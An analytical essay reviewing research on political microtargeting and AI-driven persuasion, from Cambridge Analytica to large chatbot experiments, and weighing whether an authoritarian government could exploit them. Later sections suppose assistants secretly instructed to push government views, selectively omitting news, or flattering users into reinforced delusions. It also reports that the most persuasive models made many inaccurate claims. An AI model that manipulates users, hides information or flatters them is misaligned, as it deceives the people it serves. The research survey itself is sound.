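Cambridge Analytica advertised that it had more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The UK Information Commissioner's Office thought this was probably an exaggeration. The most detailed dataset on the regulator's incomplete list had about 3,000 items per person and covered 100 million people, and much of the data came from ordinary commercial suppliers. The company's analysts mostly used free, standard software, and some staff doubted that the predictions were as good as the company's leaders claimed in public.

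Nobody has established whether any of this changed an election result. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not trace particular data to particular adverts. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) states that the company was involved in Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. The ICO found no such role. Kogan's data concerned American voters, and the company had done only limited work on a party's membership list for a different group, Leave.EU. The ICO's account is the better evidence because its investigators had searched the servers.

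Even so, some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. A former member of a parliamentary committee that had followed the case complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. It did not cover, for example, a Channel 4 News report that Donald Trump's campaign had tried to deter African-Americans from voting.

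Keeping people away from the polls doesn't require changing their opinions, and it is closer to what a ruler wants before a protest march, which is for people to stay home. On Wisconsin, a university alumni magazine, describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans installed an app that recorded the adverts they saw before the 2016 election. Those who saw Facebook adverts discouraging voting were 1.9% less likely to vote. But the advertisers may have targeted people who were already unlikely to vote.

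Facebook paid the ICO £500,000, and in 2019 American regulators approved a $5 billion fine, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*. Facebook could deserve both fines for failing to protect its users' data even if the adverts changed no votes.

### How Likes reveal personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To predict these traits from online behaviour, researchers first need people who have answered a personality questionnaire and shared their data. A project called myPersonality collected the Facebook Likes of millions of users along with their answers to 100 questions. Researchers could then find, for instance, that people who liked the television series *Stargate* were more introverted than average. A single Like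 is weak evidence, but a program can combine hundreds of them to estimate the personality of someone who has never answered the questionnaire.

Simchon and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that a computer with 300 of a person's Likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing the prediction with the person's own answers, so any flattering mistakes people make about themselves carry over. Predictions also go out of date. For example, a series that mainly introverts watch in its first year may have a much broader audience by its fifth.

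Cambridge Analytica's predictions were probably worse than this. The ICO found that the company's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were likely to be much less accurate for anyone new. A model can learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere, such as a few introverts in the sample all liking the same bakery.

Even a perfect personality score would not reveal whether someone wants the government gone, since an extravert may support or oppose it. However, Simchon and colleagues mention a review of 327 studies which concluded that personal data could reliably reveal many characteristics, including sensitive ones such as sexual orientation. Cambridge Analytica also predicted party support, but in a country where people can state it openly. It is much harder to predict the opinions of people who are afraid to express them, which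 condition (a) for a new kind of control requires.

### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test of personality targeting, which consisted of three Facebook advertising campaigns for consumer products. Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers targeted users with Likes typical of people who scored very high or very low on a personality trait.

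For a British beauty retailer, researchers wrote separate adverts for extraverted and introverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences. The adverts reached 3.1 million users in a week, and 390 purchases followed. Users who saw an advert that matched their personality made about 15 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with about 10 among those who saw one that did not. That is an increase of roughly 50%, but only about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked.

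The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 users, with adverts tailored to people high or low in openness. Users who saw an advert matching their personality were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one, and the difference was mainly among people low in openness.

These two campaigns compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, so the gap could have come from good matches helping or from bad matches doing harm. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires a third, untailored advert. The last campaign, for a puzzle game, came closer to this comparison. The game's audience was mostly introverted, so Matz and colleagues tested the company's usual excitable advert against a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The share of users who installed the game was 0.37% with the calmer advert and 0.32% with the usual one. The calmer advert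 may have appealed more to everyone, though the researchers' further analysis suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson made the more basic objection in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the adverts at random. A researcher can choose an audience, but Facebook's software selects which people in that audience see each advert, partly by predicting who will respond. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of an advert from the effect of the software's choice of viewers. For example, the software might show a lively make-up advert mainly to students in the extraverted audience and mainly to pensioners in the introverted one. If students buy more make-up than pensioners, the advert will sell more to the extraverted audience even if personality is irrelevant.

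Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The original results had also held up when they adjusted for users' age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. This weakens the objection, but Facebook has much more data on its users than age and gender, including data that predict what they will buy. The campaigns are therefore suggestive evidence that matching can sell products, but much weaker evidence about its effect on political opinions.

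### Tests with political messages

Researchers can avoid the problem by running surveys in which they assign the messages themselves. MIT News' *Study* describes how Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues did this in work published in 2023. They showed more than 23,000 people different video adverts about either an American immigration bill or a universal basic income, and used the results to train a program to predict which advert would work best on which kind of person. They then tested the program on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the advert the program chose for them, others saw the one that had done best overall or one picked at random, and a control group saw none.

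Choosing each person's advert by one characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the advert that worked best overall. If the best single advert raised support for a policy by three percentage points, targeted adverts would raise it by about five. Using several characteristics at once was no more effective than using one. The gain differed considerably between the two policies, and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Rand concluded that targeting is often worthwhile but is "clearly not mind control".

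This is the best evidence that microtargeting can meet condition (b), that a tailored message persuades a person more than an untailored one would. But the program needed only one fact about each person, which a government could get from a membership list. It also needed honest answers from thousands of people to learn which adverts worked. Rand points out that a shop can see who bought its product, while a political campaign struggles to find out what voters think or how they voted. A dictator would find this even harder, because frightened people would hide their real opinions of the adverts from his pollsters.

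Simchon and colleagues tested targeting by personality with ten real political adverts from Facebook. They used a language model to score how strongly each advert would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, with 440 and 804 British participants, people rated how persuasive the adverts were on a five-point scale. Each standard deviation of mismatch between the person's openness and the advert's score lowered the rating by less than a tenth of a point. The effect was smaller when AI rewrote adverts to suit people high or low in openness. With GPT-3 it was too small to distinguish from chance, and with ChatGPT it was about 0.03 points.

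These are ratings of adverts, which are only loosely related to changes of opinion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that matched political adverts kept an advantage even when a pop-up told people about the targeting. That may not be true of propaganda from a secret police force, whose involvement people would probably resent more than a campaign's.

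### Messages written for one person

Choosing among existing adverts limits how closely a message can fit each person. Language models can instead write a new message for each person, and *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with 8,587 Americans. Participants gave details such as their age, religion, job and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each for one of four policy positions. Some people got an argument based on one to nine of their own details, some got one based on false details, some got one written without any personal details, and a control group read nothing.

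The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored | Not tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

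On average, the untailored messages did slightly better than the tailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. They did clearly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 nine details about a person was no more useful than giving it one. In 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, but again tailored messages had no demonstrable advantage over a single generic message.

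Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons. GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or reduced them to stereotypes, so that a religious woman of 60 received an argument written for an imaginary typical one. Better models could fix both problems, and today's are far better than the GPT-4 of July 2023. A third possible reason is that the best argument for a policy is about the policy itself and works on most people. If so, a more capable model would write better messages for everybody without making tailoring more valuable. Hackenburg and Margetts also thought that tailoring might add more in a conversation than in the single messages they tested.

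A government could therefore use AI to write one persuasive message and send it to everyone, without needing a model of each citizen. That could still be dangerous, but it would be a more effective version of the posters and radio broadcasts that rulers have used for generations.

### Newer tests on adverts and donations

Newer experiments have not settled whether tailoring helps. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that phone adverts written for people high in openness appealed more to those people than to others (4.14 out of 5 against 3.71). Adverts written for anxious people appealed to them no more than to anyone else. This part of the work, first published in 2024, used the older model GPT-3.5 and 400 participants, and had no untailored advert for comparison. In a newer experiment with 800 people, the same team replaced personality tailoring with general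 techniques, such as citing experts or the product's popularity. Participants preferred the AI's adverts to human-made ones 59% of the time.

In April 2026, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg's *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured what people did with money, though only ten cents. Each participant read six posts from cancer charities and could divide the ten cents among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a quite different person, and some were generic.

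Tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones in the first study, with 658 Americans, but they did in the second, with 642. Participants in the second study gave 13.7% of their money to the charity with a tailored post, 11.1% to one with a generic post and 11.0% to one with a wrongly tailored post.

Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written posts in both studies, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain the different results. The human-written posts in the first study came from behavioural scientists writing for all sorts of people, while those in the second came from ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. Knowing their audience well may have helped these writers, but the gain from tailoring did not differ clearly between human and AI posts, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

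### The cost of getting someone wrong

Wrongly tailored messages can be less persuasive than generic ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages based on false details were about half as persuasive as generic ones. In both of Caffier and colleagues' studies, readers also found wrongly tailored AI posts less persuasive than generic ones. In the second study, the wrongly tailored posts scored 4.55 out of 7 and the generic posts 4.94. Correctly tailored AI posts scored 4.93, no better than generic. Donations in that study did not fall below the generic level, so the effect of wrong tailoring on behavior is less certain than its effect on what people think of the message.

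These results mean that tailoring is worthwhile only if the predictions are good enough. Suppose correct tailoring adds one percentage point to the effect of a generic message, and wrong tailoring takes away three, which is roughly what it cost in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. If the model is right about a share *r* of the population, the average gain in points is

*r* − 3 × (1 − *r*) = 4*r* − 3.

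This is positive only if the model is right about more than three-quarters of the population. Below that, the government would do better to send everyone the generic message.

Preference falsification makes mistargeting more likely, because people who hide their opposition would get messages written for loyalists. The regime would then most often misjudge the people it most needs to persuade. It could reduce these errors by tailoring messages only to facts that people can't easily fake, such as their age or job, but those reveal much less about what would persuade them.

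### What a small gain is worth

A small effect can still decide an election. Simchon and colleagues simulated adverts that matched people's personalities perfectly rather than moderately well. In the simulation, another 2,490 of every 100,000 people would rate the adverts as more persuasive than not. Finding an advert persuasive is very different from changing one's vote, but if only one in ten of these additional people changed their vote, that would be 249 per 100,000.

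In a country with a million voters, a candidate who would otherwise lose by 498,000 votes to 502,000 pays to reach everyone with adverts matched to their personalities. If the adverts persuade 2,490 of her opponent's supporters to switch, or about one voter in 400, she wins by 500,490 to 499,510. But her opponent would probably buy matched adverts too, which would cancel out much of her gain.

Now suppose that a dictator rules the same country, that 600,000 of its people want him gone, and that he uses the same adverts with the same success. He wins over 2,490 of them, leaving 597,510 opponents. This does not win him office, because he was never going to let a vote remove him. The generals who might overthrow him have no reason to think he is any safer, and the remaining opponents could still form just as large a crowd. He can also close a newspaper or arrest his rival, which the candidate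 cannot do, and which might help him more than any advert.

The adverts would matter more to a ruler who could lose an election. Elections have ended many autocratic regimes since 2000, so such rulers are not rare. They can cheat, but a large fraud is harder to hide than a small one and may set off protests. A ruler who expects 49% of the vote might therefore find it safer to persuade another 1% than to fake their votes.

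## Single conversations with AI: how much tailoring adds

Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones, but they thought tailoring might add more in a conversation, because a chatbot, unlike an advert, can respond when someone explains why they disagree. Researchers have since tested conversations on tens of thousands of people, and the largest of these experiments measured the effect of personalisation directly.

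### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations covered 707 issues spanning most of British politics, from immigration to public-sector pay. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

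Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with the control group. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or three to four points.

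The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversations:

- They gave the model the person's first rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained the model further on successful conversations, together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party.
- They had the model draft a dozen or more replies at each step, and a second program used the same personal information to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

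Untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points, and tailoring added 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.2. No method of tailoring added more than one point in any of the experiment's three studies. Tailoring therefore works, but it made the conversations only about 5% more persuasive. The published version by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that other changes had much larger effects.

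| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their *post-training*, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Good post-training could matter more than a model's size. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

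A government would not need a leading model either. Llama3.1-8B is a small model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. Adding a program to pick its replies raised its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as that of the older GPT-4o.

The figure of 0.43 points measures only how much advance information adds to what people reveal as they talk. If a nurse tells an untailored chatbot that she opposes a strike because her patients would suffer, it can address that worry without having a file on her. Such adaptation may account for some of the three points that conversation gained over a written message, though conversations also have room for more arguments. Either way, the government would not need a model of each citizen, since the nurse supplied the information herself.

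### Facts, true and false

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. By that measure, tailoring added about as much as one and a half extra claims. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement and sharing experiences, both try to suit an argument to the listener. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may respond better to these techniques when a human uses them.

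When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors more likely arose because a model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and tailoring would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.1, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. A listener in a free country can look up a suspicious figure, but an authoritarian government can censor the page that corrects it, so inaccuracy would hinder its persuasion less.

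### A smaller study that found more

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They told some opponents, both human and AI, the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

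GPT-4 with these facts did best. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up more in agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without the facts. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Put another way, when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Humans with the facts did no better than humans without them.

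But a comparison with humans combines the effect of tailoring with GPT-4's general skill at debating. The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The researchers now say they cannot conclude from this comparison that tailoring helped.

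### How both results can hold

The two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. Only about 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had facts about them, and another 150 when it did not, so chance could have affected the result a lot. Suppose 40% of people would agree with GPT-4 after an untailored debate. The corrected estimate implies that tailoring would raise this to about 50%, but anything from 39% to 60% would fit the data. The small gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured falls within that range.

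The choice of measure also makes one effect look bigger than the other. Salvi and colleagues used a five-step scale and reported a 49% rise in odds, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures are in different units, so they can't be compared directly.

The untailored chatbot in the debates was also weaker. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Without personal facts, it was not clearly more persuasive than a human. In every group except the one that faced the tailored GPT-4, people tended to become more convinced of the side they had just argued for.

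A chatbot that can write only a few sentences has to choose its argument well. If it has been told that its opponent is unemployed, it can argue that school uniforms save parents money. A chatbot with room for 25 claims can raise cost, bullying, discipline and other issues, and one of them will probably appeal to the opponent even without tailoring. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts about opponents mainly affected which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style hardly changed. If so, tailoring should be most useful in short messages. That would fit the gains that Tappin and colleagues found with video adverts, but not Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that tailoring added nothing to 200-word messages.

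*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar result on tailoring to the larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but its interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation does help, and their finding is more reliable because their sample was far larger.

### Elections and human rivals

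Opinions on a single policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, conducted during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and that they again persuaded people through relevant facts and evidence.

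If most of the persuasion came from facts, a ruler facing an election he could lose could get the same results without a profile of each voter. In the three countries, anyone could build a chatbot for the other candidate, but an authoritarian government could ban its rival's chatbot.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in how persuasive AI and people were. Results varied widely between studies, partly because the studies used different models, topics and formats.

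The meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about tailoring, because only one of its 12 comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues, involved a tailored AI. It is also out of date, since some of its studies used GPT-3 and its search ended in May 2025. Simon mentions a more recent experiment in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at persuading people to donate money. Even an AI that only matched a human would greatly help a secret police force, since the Stasi had to find, train and supervise every student it sent to argue with the peace circle in Pankow.

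### From opinions to actions

A ruler may care more about what people do than about what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI's effect on both in 14,779 British adults. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address.

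In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had talked to an AI about something non-political. In the second, which used other persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. The conversations also led people to give slightly more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine every technique. Across versions of the conversation, the effect on opinions was not clearly correlated with the effect on signing. The first experiment had only 15 versions and the second only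 eight, so a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. But people's reports of how much they had learned also suggest a difference, since they strongly predicted changes of opinion and did not predict signing.

In the larger experiment, tailoring produced a tiny gain in changing people's opinions. If persuading people to act works differently, tailoring could matter more for actions, or not at all. The success of the combined strategy weakly suggests that it matters more, because the model could choose techniques to suit the conversation. However, that strategy beat the next best by only 2.5 points, and having more techniques might have helped even if the model had used them in the same way on everyone.

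The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the signatures they produced came mainly from existing supporters. A government might therefore find it easier to get its supporters to a rally than to get its opponents to act for it. It would usually want opponents to do nothing, which is an easier request, but the experiments did not test that. An opposition movement could use the same technique to mobilise its sympathisers if it could reach them. But signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries no risk, so these results are a poor guide to whether a chatbot could get someone to join an illegal march.

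### Reading the body

In the experiments so far, the chatbot had only the information that people had given it or the researchers. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot information that people had not chosen to share. Twenty-four volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the researchers gave the chatbot the measurements and instructed it to infer the person's state and adjust its tone.

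The chatbot moved people 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale with the measurements than without them, equivalent to nine or ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. A nine- or ten-point difference would be far larger than any personalisation effect in the British experiment. But with only 24 people the estimate is very rough, and the true effect could be as small as one point on the 0 to 100 scale.

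The extra persuasion may also not have come from the measurements. In the other conversations, Wei and colleagues removed both the measurements and the instruction to adjust the tone. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had both, so it may have persuaded more people by sounding more confident. A better test would secretly give the chatbot another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the effect would not depend on their own measurements.

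Halfway through the study, Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors. After that, people no longer rated the chatbot with the measurements as much more persuasive than the one without. Its effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink, although the study was too small to rule out a decrease. A government could not count on keeping such sensors secret, but the chatbot might still sway people who knew about them.

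Harari imagined a bracelet that would expose people who were angry at the leader, and a false reading could send someone to a labour camp. Mistakes matter much less when a chatbot uses the same signals to choose its tone. If it mistakes fear for anger, it may fail to persuade the person.

### Attention and cost

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention, since researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and nobody pays voters to do so at home. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly argues that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult because most people follow little political news and AI is unlikely to change that. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe attention as a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may be the ones people are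 least willing to have.

People may also object to being approached by a political chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People found contact by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to campaigners who openly wanted to persuade rather than inform them. But the use of AI did not clearly make them less willing to take part. They were also reacting only to a description. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of the people facing GPT-4 guessed that it was an AI, and it still persuaded some of them.

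Having to get people's attention adds to the price of AI persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper, but by less than one might expect from software that can write an argument for a fraction of a cent. If tailoring made each conversation 5% more effective at no extra cost, the $48 would fall to about $46.

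A rich government could easily afford these prices. At $48 each, persuading 14 million people, or 1% of China's population, would cost about $670 million. Many of them would later return to their earlier views. If the effect faded as quickly as it did in the British experiment, each person still persuaded after a month would have cost well over $100, although the effects of traditional campaigning fade too.

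Getting people's attention may be less of an obstacle than it seems. People in the British experiment talked for more than three times the required number of exchanges. Many people also spend time with an assistant for other reasons, so nobody has to attract them to a political chatbot. Companies have started to sell access to that attention. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes adverts in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and reports that OpenAI announced in January that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. A government that controlled the assistant could insert an opinion where a company would put an advert. But a remark in the middle of a lesson plan is much shorter than a nine-minute debate and would probably persuade less.

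An authoritarian government can also force people to pay attention, for example by making a session with an approved chatbot part of school or civil service training. That would solve the problem of exposure, but the experiments used volunteers, and their results may not apply to people who are forced to take part. A civil servant who has to talk to the party's chatbot may learn to agree with it quickly to end the session.

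Simon adds that it is even harder to shift a view that someone already holds. The British results only partly support this. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4, although they also had more room to move. How strongly people hold a view may matter more than whether they have one. On the topics Americans felt most strongly about, Salvi and colleagues could not show that even the tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human.

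### From paid volunteers to frightened citizens

Most of the issues in these experiments had little bearing on the participants' daily lives. Someone with a vague opinion about rail fares may change it when a chatbot gives her ten facts she had never heard. A man whose brother is in prison for joking about the president already knows the fact that matters most to him, and he is likely to distrust a chatbot he thinks belongs to the government. But many citizens of authoritarian countries know little about foreign wars or policies that barely affect them, and a government might persuade them about these as easily as the researchers persuaded British participants.

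Fear would make the training data unreliable, as it would for targeted adverts. The program that picked the most persuasive replies learned from 56,283 conversations with people who had no reason to lie. In a police state, it would learn which replies make people pretend to agree. The government could train it on volunteers abroad instead, but what persuades British volunteers about taxes may not persuade Iranians about the headscarf.

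Censorship would help the government, because the effect of a conversation might last longer where every newspaper and every approved chatbot repeats the same claim. Among British participants, the effect shrank within a month, perhaps partly because they could still hear the other side after the experiment. None of the experiments tested whether censorship prolongs the effect, and prolonging it this way would not require tailoring.

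A government could also know far more about each person than the researchers did. In the British experiment, the models had at most a short explanation of a person's view and nine facts about them. A security service might have ten years of messages, purchases and medical records. This is the best reason to expect a larger personalisation effect in the future, especially as newer models can make sense of much more information at once. The existing evidence gives that expectation only modest support, because the person's own explanation of their view should have been among the most useful things for a persuader to know, yet it added very little to the models' persuasiveness.

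More data about a person could be much more useful for threats than for arguments. A good argument for a policy works on many kinds of people, while a threat to block a daughter's university admission works only on a parent whose daughter is applying. None of these experiments compared tailored threats with standard ones, and a university ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did.

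## Assistants that remember their users: how long influence lasts

The conversation experiments measured how much a stranger could persuade someone in about ten minutes. Amodei's warning concerns an AI agent that has learned about its user over years, which could have a different kind of influence. People might trust an assistant that has given them good advice for months, and a remark too weak to change anyone's mind the first time might do so after a hundred repetitions.

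Many people already have an assistant that could play this part. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. Companies also offer *personal agents*, which do tasks on the user's behalf. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things. OpenAI first limited them to subscribers paying $100 a month, then opened them to those paying $20 in December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, CNA reported in October. Both can access a user's emails, calendar and logins (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

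### How memory gives an operator influence

A chatbot can remember someone without any change to the model. Software summarises earlier conversations and adds the summary to the start of the next one, along with the company's standing instructions. All of this becomes part of the model's input, but the user usually sees none of it.

A government that controlled the company behind an assistant could change what the assistant says to millions of people by adding a line to its instructions. Suppose the government added an instruction to mention the punishment of corrupt officials whenever corruption comes up. A schoolteacher who plans her lessons with the assistant would then hear about these cases every few weeks. If the assistant remembered their earlier conversations, it could also time its messages, for example by praising the new health insurance just after her mother's operation.

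An agent can also influence its user by choosing what she sees. If it reads the news for her each morning, it can leave out a strike in the next town. She could not challenge this omission as she could a claim, because she would not know about it.

### Five days of personal advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of giving an AI memory of its users. They had people talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, and 992 people completed all five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI. The first had no memory of earlier days. The second received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's character, hobbies and life events.

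People felt closer to the AI as the week went on, and found it more competent and useful. Versions with memory or a user profile made no detectable difference to these changes, although people noticed that these versions knew more about them. In a separate task, people using these versions were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI.

Personalisation at first made people less willing to take the AI's advice, even in the version with memory, which had no stored information about them on the first day. The cause may therefore have been the instruction to personalise answers rather than any information about the users. By the fifth day, the difference had shrunk by about half in the group with profiles.

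People seemed to reveal more to the version with memory, giving it about 3.3 pieces of personal information per conversation, against 3.0 for the version without. The gap grew over the week, but the difference in averages is small enough that it could be due to chance. People did not describe the conversations with memory as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. If the effect is real, memory might help a secret police force learn about people more than it helps to persuade them, at least while they don't suspect who is listening.

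By the end, people were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those whose AI had no profile of them also became less comfortable asking other people. People often find out through friends who else is unhappy with the government, so a ruler might welcome this change even if the assistant never changed anyone's opinion.

The study is only indirect evidence about political persuasion, because the AI gave relationship advice and was not trying to change anyone's views. Every participant used an AI, so some of the changes over the week could have come from the topics or from answering the same questions every day. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, far larger than the gain from tailoring in the large British experiment. A small effect that grew over a year could easily have gone unnoticed in five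 days.

### Companions, flattery and delusions

Companion chatbots offer longer relationships, but most of their users sought them out. Akbulut and colleagues describe interviews with Replika users, which found that long use could make people feel close to the chatbot and emotionally safe with it. They also summarise a randomised experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its users had some effect on how attached they became. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations did not make it more appealing or affect users' emotional health, but people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

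Some groups may be much more susceptible than the average user. The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A psychologist at Fudan University told Xinhua that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, patient and compliant. The survey does not show that chatbots changed what these children believed.

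The delusions that Amodei mentions are the most alarming sign of what long conversations can do, but they are a poor guide to how the average user is affected. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users made delusions worse in one user in 100,000. That would be 5,000 people, which could lead to many news reports and hospital admissions even if everyone else were unaffected. Reports of individual patients also can't show how many would have become ill anyway.

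Flattery probably explains part of the danger. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which *sycophantic* AI, which tells users what they want to hear, made people less willing to repair conflicts with others. When a sycophantic chatbot reinforces a delusion, it agrees with an idea that came from the user. A government, however, usually wants to move people towards an opinion they do not hold. A sycophantic assistant would tell the schoolteacher that she is right about corruption. An assistant that argued with her might persuade her, but she might also enjoy it less and use it less.

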